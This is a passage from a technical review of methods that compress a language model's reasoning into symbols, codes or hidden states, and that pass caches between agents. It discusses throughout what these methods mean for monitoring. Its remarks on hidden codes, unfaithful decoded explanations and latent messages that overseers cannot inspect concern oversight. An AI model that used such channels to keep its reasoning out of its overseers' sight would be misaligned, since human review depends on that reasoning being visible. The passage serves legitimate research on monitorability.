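| ARC Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
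| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

Hiding the question made little difference on three of the tasks. It lowered the score by 13 points on MMLU, where a useful chain may have to repeat much of the question and all four possible answers in 150 tokens. The 6-point loss on GSM8K may have come more from training than from the bottleneck. With the question still hidden, two simpler training methods reached 61.6% and 62.2% on GSM8K, close to the 63.3% of the model that was given the question, though neither method closed the gap on MMLU.

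These results show no sign of regularisation. Hiding the question improved scores by at most 1.3 points, and Viteri and colleagues do not report how well the two versions fitted their training problems. The bottleneck produces reasoning text that contains enough information to reach the answer, but it lowers scores by 3.6 points on average.

They checked this by damaging the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On ARC Challenge, the model with the question hidden lost 25 points more than the model that could see it, averaged over types and amounts of damage. The difference was 5 points on GSM8K, and there was none on addition. Some difference is unavoidable, because a model that can see the question can always start again from the question.

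Training made the model's reasoning on addition problems easier to check. Before training, the model listed all the numbers and then gave a wrong total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time, in steps such as "6 + 89 = 95", each of which a reader can verify.

On GSM8K, the reasoning also became more useful to other models, including GPT-2, which Viteri and colleagues consider too weak to decode sophisticated hidden messages. This is good evidence against a private code. However, GPT-2 would also do well if the text gave a poor explanation and then stated the answer, so the test can't show that the explanation is sound. They acknowledge that the model could work out an answer while reading the question and justify it afterwards. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

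### Sixty-four symbols instead of words

A chain of thought can also be shortened by writing it in new symbols instead of words. Abstract Chain-of-Thought, developed by Ramji and colleagues at IBM, adds 64 symbols to a model's vocabulary. The model writes up to 128 of them and then responds in ordinary language. Each symbol carries at most 6 bits, so the longest chain carries at most 768 bits, about as much as 44 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 could.

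The new symbols mean nothing at first, so the model has to be trained to use them. Ramji and colleagues start with ordinary written solutions and insert random symbols between the reasoning and the response. The positions that hold the symbols can attend to the written reasoning, but the response can attend only to the question and the symbols. The model can therefore use the reasoning only through what it stores at those positions. They then remove the written reasoning, let the model choose symbols from the question alone, and train it on those symbols followed by the correct response. After three rounds of both steps, they use reinforcement learning to reward symbols that lead to good responses, as judged by another language model.

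This table compares the result with the best text version of Qwen3-8B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. The AlpacaEval figure is the share of general requests on which a judge preferred the model's response over a reference response.

| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | Symbols | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
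| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4% | 496 | 60.8% | 225 |

On MATH-500, the symbols cut the text by a factor of 11.6 and lowered the score by 1.8 points. The differences were about two questions on GPQA Diamond and a third of a question on AIME, so they could easily be chance. Scores on HotpotQA and AlpacaEval rose slightly.

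The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was evidently still doing much of its reasoning on these hard problems in words. It could write at most 128 symbols per problem, so at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens were in the ordinary response that followed the symbols.

It is also unclear how much the symbols contribute. One comparison method gradually removes written steps during training without replacing them. On MATH-500, it scored 88.6% with 169 tokens, while the symbol method scored 88.0% with 173 before reinforcement learning. Much of the saving on MATH-500 therefore seems to come from teaching the model to work without text, as with Coconut on ProsQA. The symbol method did better on the other two main tests and in smaller models.

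The symbols seem to carry some information. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by about 8 points, while shuffling the steps of written reasoning lowered it by 11. Keeping only the first 32 symbols reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 84.6%. But some of these drops may have occurred because shuffled or shortened sequences are unfamiliar to the model, so giving the model intact symbols from a different problem would be a better test.

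An intermediate number of symbols worked best, as in several of the experiments on small networks. Scores rose as the vocabulary grew from 1 symbol to 64, then levelled off or fell slightly up to 512. The model rarely used many of the symbols in a large vocabulary, so they may have had too little training. Ramji and colleagues do not report how well the different versions fitted the training data, so the decline is weak evidence of regularisation. In the main results, the model reached about the same accuracy with far less text.

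This more efficient reasoning isn't legible, because a reader sees only a string of arbitrary symbols. Ramji and colleagues offer the method for settings where people don't need to read the reasoning. The symbols don't count as readable text under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, so in the earlier example of a 60-layer model, 128 of them would raise the opaque serial depth from 4,920 to about 630,000.

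### Codes made from pictures of text

Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), the method in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, turns written solutions into codes. It draws each solution as an image, uses a network built for reading documents to compress the image into a short series of vectors, and rounds each vector to one of 10,000 codes. A decoder learns to recover the original text from the codes, so that the codes keep the text's content. The language model learns to write the codes in place of the solution, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning.

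The results for Qwen3-4B show what such strong compression can cost.

| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | DLR | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic) | 98.5% | 58 | 97.8% | 4.3 |
| SVAMP | 82.9% | 54 | 72.3% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 120 | 62.2% | 6.5 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 52.3% | 189 | 19.3% | 7.0 |

The codes are about 20 times shorter than the text. Using them instead of text lowers the score by less than a point on the easiest set and by 33 points on GSM-Hard. Seven codes can carry at most 93 bits, and a single seven-digit number can take 23 bits, so the codes have little room for several large intermediate results. Calculating with large numbers may also be harder for the model when it can't write out the digits.

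On competition mathematics, the comparison depends on model size. The text models here had only supervised training, so the DLR column without reinforcement learning is the fairer comparison.

| Model, accuracy on MATH-500 | Written reasoning | DLR, supervised only | DLR, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 29.2% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 55.8% | 35.4% | 44.6% |
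| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 69.4% | 39.8% | 54.0% |

The smallest model scored higher with about 29 codes than with 325 tokens of text, but its lead was only 0.2 points before reinforcement learning, which the text model never received. At 8 billion parameters, supervised DLR trailed text by almost 30 points. Larger models seem to gain much more from writing at length, and earlier continuous methods also fell further behind text as models grew. Using codes saved tokens in every case, but there is no good evidence that it improved generalisation over text.

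Supervised DLR did beat a version that answered immediately, scoring 47.4% against 27.4% on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. The codes themselves may not explain this gain, since *CALR* found that a supervised DLR model did almost as well with random codes as with its own.

Unlike Ramji and colleagues' symbols, DLR's codes come with a decoder that translates them into text. For a question about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the decoder produced the right calculations, 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gave the distances in miles. For a question about a worker called Eliza, it wrote about "Ethan" and "extra comic pays", but still gave the correct amounts for regular and overtime pay. The decoder doesn't see the question, so those numbers must have come from the codes.

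Reinforcement learning partly rewards codes whose translation leads a separate language model to the right answer. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3% and did not lower it on any of the other three arithmetic tests. Making the codes easier to translate therefore did not visibly reduce the model's capability. But the separate model was also given the question, so it could sometimes reach the right answer despite a bad translation.

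A translation can also be accurate without describing the reasoning behind the answer. If a model ignores its codes, even a perfect decoder would give a monitor a plausible solution that had little influence on the model's answer.

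## Text and hidden states as messages between agents

Many AI systems consist of several agents, each a language model with its own task, such as planning or checking. They usually communicate in text: one model writes its conclusions, and the next reads them and computes its own keys and values for every token. A model that continues its own text can reuse its KV cache, but a second model starts with an empty one. It has to rebuild the sender's understanding from the text alone and can't recover anything the sender left out.

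Some researchers therefore have agents send internal states instead of text. This could give the receiver more information or, separately, save the time it takes to write and reread the message.

### Passing stored attention states

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, first tested whether the cache for a piece of text can hold useful information from outside that text. They showed a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. The model scored 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when it never saw the examples and 63.4% when they stayed in the cache. The keys and values for the question evidently held most of the useful information from the examples.

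Their method, Cache-to-Cache (C2C), uses this to pass information from one model, the sharer, to another, the receiver. Both read the same question. At each layer, a small network called a fuser then corrects the receiver's cache:

new cache(n) = R(n) + F(n)(R(n), S(n))

R(n) is the receiver's cache at layer n, S(n) is the sharer's cache at the matching layer, and F(n) is the fuser. The software pairs the two models' layers from the last one backward. If the models split text into tokens differently, it re-splits each of the receiver's tokens with the sharer's vocabulary and uses the longest piece. A learned gate can switch off the correction at any layer.

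Training changes only the fusers, which learn from 500,000 general examples to help the receiver predict the right response. In the main experiment, the fusers have 478 million parameters, compared with the receiver's 596 million, and training took about 45 GPU-hours.

The table shows accuracy and time per question for Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer. All four tests are multiple choice.

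| Test | Receiver alone | With the sharer's text | With the sharer's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 35.5% (0.29 s) | 41.0% (1.52 s) | 42.9% (0.40 s) |
| OpenBookQA | 39.2% (0.27 s) | 44.0% (0.81 s) | 52.6% (0.30 s) |
| ARC Challenge | 41.0% (0.29 s) | 49.5% (1.00 s) | 54.5% (0.36 s) |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 32.0% (0.26 s) | 35.9% (1.51 s) | 41.8% (0.34 s) |

C2C is faster because the sharer doesn't generate any text. In a breakdown for MMLU-Redux, communicating in text took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sharer spent 1,312 generating roughly 80 tokens. The receiver read its input, including the sharer's text, in 32 milliseconds, 5 more than it needed for the question alone. In C2C, fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

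The accuracy comparison is less fair to text. Fu and colleagues told the sharer to write one sentence of background knowledge and not to answer the question, although it could have passed on its answer in a single letter. They also tried a much stronger sharer, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 77% on these tests by itself. The receiver reached 45% with this sharer's text, 51% with its cache, and 69% with its cache and a more complex fuser. If the prompt had let the sharer give its answer, a receiver that copied it would have scored 77%.

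Much of C2C's gain also came from something other than a second model's knowledge. The receiver averaged 37.0% on the four tests in the table. Fine-tuning it on the same data, with no sharer, raised this to 41.5%. With a fuser, the average was 46.4% when the sharer was a second copy of the receiver and 48.0% when it was Qwen2.5-0.5B. A copy of the receiver adds no knowledge, so only about 1.6 of the 11 points clearly depended on having a different model.

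Text and caches can also complement each other. On GSM8K, the receiver scored 61.2% with a written interpretation of the problem, 62.6% with C2C and 78.0% with both.

### Latent thoughts among several agents

LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, needs no training because all its agents use the same model. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. The planner reads the question and its instructions, then takes up to 80 latent steps, as in Coconut. Coconut had to train a model to accept hidden states as inputs, whereas LatentMAS multiplies each one by a fixed matrix:

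W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in

W_in contains the input embedding of every token, W_out turns a top-layer state into token scores, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which reverses a matrix as closely as possible. Roughly, the matrix turns a hidden state that gives "68" a high score into a vector close to the input embedding of "68". The researchers compute the matrix once from the model's existing weights. Using it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three tests.

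The software then places the planner's keys and values from every layer in front of the critic's cache. The critic and refiner also work in latent steps and pass on their caches in the same way, and only the solver writes text.

Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver produces the same output from this cache as it would by processing the sender's outputs again, and they call the transfer lossless. The theorem also means that passing the cache gives the receiver no more information than passing the same latent vectors and recomputing the cache from them. Any additional information must come from the latent steps themselves. For Qwen3-8B, they estimate that latent steps can be 377 times as efficient as text, but this figure is an upper limit on capacity that assumes each number in the hidden state has three usable values.

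The results below are for Qwen3-8B with the four agents in sequence. Each time is for a full run of the test.

| Test | One agent | Text messages | LatentMAS | Tokens written, text → latent | Seconds, text → latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 → 860 | 1,739 → 543 |
| ARC Challenge | 91.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2,252 → 529 | 2,059 → 703 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 → 1,555 | 1,923 → 928 |
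| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,695 → 1,164 | 3,628 → 1,275 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 17,986 → 4,571 | 5,771 → 854 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 45,088 → 8,699 | 3,150 → 820 |

The savings in tokens and time are large and consistent, but the gains in accuracy are small. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text of 2.8% when agents work in sequence and 4.6% when a summariser combines the work of several specialists. The gains in the individual Qwen3 results in their tables average only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. Text matched or beat LatentMAS in 13 of these 48 Qwen3 comparisons.

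One of their experiments suggests that when agents reason in text, passing on their caches may work less well than passing on the text. Agents that reasoned in text but passed on caches scored 90.1% on GSM8K, 68.0% on MBPP+ and 71.2% on MedQA, all lower than the system that used text throughout. Zou and colleagues compare this version only with the full LatentMAS, which did better, and conclude that latent reasoning and latent communication both contribute.

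### What the receiver takes from the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS by replacing the cache passed between agents with one from a different problem, as *CALR* did with latent vectors. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either cache. On ARC Challenge it scored 96.6% with the right cache and 97.0% with the wrong one, and on MedQA 75.2% and 74.8%. In seven such comparisons across three sizes of Qwen3, the right cache clearly helped only the smallest model on GSM8K, by 1.5 points.

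On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, far more than replacing it with a cache from another problem did. A cache from another problem still has the form the receiver normally gets and includes the sender's general instructions, which may be enough. A cache of zeros may disrupt the model.

Caches can carry specific facts when the receiver needs them. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four pairs of made-up words and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only about 24% of them with a cache from irrelevant pairs. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model scored about 85% with the right cache and almost 100% when it read the facts as text.

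C2C failed this test. Its receiver scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with one from a different question, though it scored almost 100% when the facts were in its prompt. Fu and colleagues trained C2C with both models reading the same text, so passing on facts that only the sharer has seen is a different task from the one it was trained for. Cheng and colleagues also warn against reading their results as a comparison of text and caches, because the text version gave the receiver the facts directly.

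Harder problems may leave more room for useful messages. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that LatentMAS's messages raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 by 15.0 points over no message. Messages taken from different problems still raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on the messages' content. Qwen3-8B also kept most of its gain when it received messages from different problems. Zhang and Emu point out that such gains can come from extra computation or reused context, as well as from the information in the messages.

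The time savings clearly come from agents writing far less text. There is much less evidence that the small gains in accuracy come from information that text would have lost. On standard tests, every agent sees the whole question, so the sender has little information that the receiver couldn't work out for itself.

### Compressing what tools return

Agents also receive text from tools such as search engines, and it can quickly fill their context. In an example from *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), search results made up 96.7% of an agent's context by its fourth step. The paper's system, Coca-Cola, replaces each set of results with 128 latent vectors.

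To compress search results for an agent, a smaller model reads the task, the agent's latest reasoning and the results. An adapter converts the smaller model's hidden states into vectors that the agent takes as input in place of token embeddings. The agent doesn't change during training. The compressor learns to keep the agent's next-action probabilities the same as they would be with the full results, and also trains on recorded actions. It can discard anything that doesn't affect what the agent does next.

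Liu and colleagues justify the use of vectors by comparing the capacity of the two kinds of message in bits:

text: n · log₂|V|

latent: m · d · log₂B

Here n is the number of text tokens, |V| is the vocabulary size, and m is the number of latent vectors. Each vector has d coordinates that can effectively carry information, which may be fewer than its full length, and the system can distinguish B values in each of these coordinates. With a vocabulary of 200,000, 128 tokens can carry about 2,250 bits. If each vector had 1,000 effective coordinates with four distinguishable values each, 128 vectors could carry 256,000 bits.

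The formula assumes that every combination of values is possible. Liu and colleagues caution that the information usable in practice depends on how well the compressor encodes the results and how well the agent can use the vectors.

This table shows how often two pairs of models gave answers that exactly matched the reference on four sets of questions that require web searches. The first pair uses Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, and the second uses GLM-4.7-Flash. The reconstruction method has the same design as Coca-Cola, but its compressor learned to reproduce the search results instead of preserving the agent's actions.

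| Agent and test | Full results | Text summary | Vectors, reconstruction | Vectors, Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.7% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 56.1% | 54.7% | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 11.0% | 23.1% | 23.7% | 25.7% |
| GLM, Natural Questions | 21.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM, TriviaQA | 41.5% | 46.0% | 38.0% | 51.5% |
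| GLM, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.5% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 28.0% |
| GLM, HotpotQA | 20.5% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 23.5% |

Coca-Cola reduced the agent's token use by 70% to 89% and the total running time by 24% to 56%, compared with using the full search results. The time saving is smaller partly because the compressor still has to read every result.

The agent also did better on every test with Coca-Cola than with the full search results. The vectors come from those same results, so they can't contain anything new apart from the compressor's own knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent does better because it has less irrelevant text to distract it.

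The reconstruction method beat text summaries in four of the eight rows and lost in the other four, so the results don't show that vectors are better than words in general. Coca-Cola's advantage seems to come largely from its training goal, which the text summariser did not share. A fair comparison would train a summariser to preserve the agent's actions too, though this would be harder because the training signal can't pass directly through written tokens.

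### The practical advantages of text

Any two language models can exchange text, even if different companies built them. LatentMAS, however, requires agents whose layers have the same shape, and C2C requires a trained fuser for each direction between two models, so connecting ten models to one another would take 90 fusers. Fu and colleagues sketch a shared format that would need only one projector and one fuser per model, but they tested it on just a few small models.

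Text is also compact. In the earlier example of a 60-layer model, each position adds nearly a megabyte to the KV cache, so a message of 1,000 positions would take almost a gigabyte, while 1,000 text tokens need about 2 kilobytes. To make cache messages smaller, *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) compresses the cache before passing it on, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from a single layer.

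Stored written messages remain usable after a developer replaces the model, but a cache works only with a compatible model. A person can also correct a wrong number in a written plan before the next agent reads it. It is hard to make such a correction in a cache or to notice that someone has altered it. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for detecting changes to a cache in transit.

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" for checking LatentMAS. In this mode, each agent writes a text response alongside its latent steps, based on the same context, but passes on only its cache. On 100 GSM8K problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right and contained errors in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the text is a reliable guide to the latent reasoning. But the same model may fail on the same hard problems whether it reasons in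 text or in latent steps, so the agreement doesn't show that the text describes what the agent passed on.

Latent messages also remove a point at which an overseer could inspect the work. If three agents based on the 60-layer model each took 80 latent steps and passed on their caches, the opaque serial depth would rise from 4,920 to about 1.2 million. Sending text along with the cache, which worked best in Fu and colleagues' GSM8K test, would give the overseer something to read, but the receiver could still act on information that appears only in the cache.
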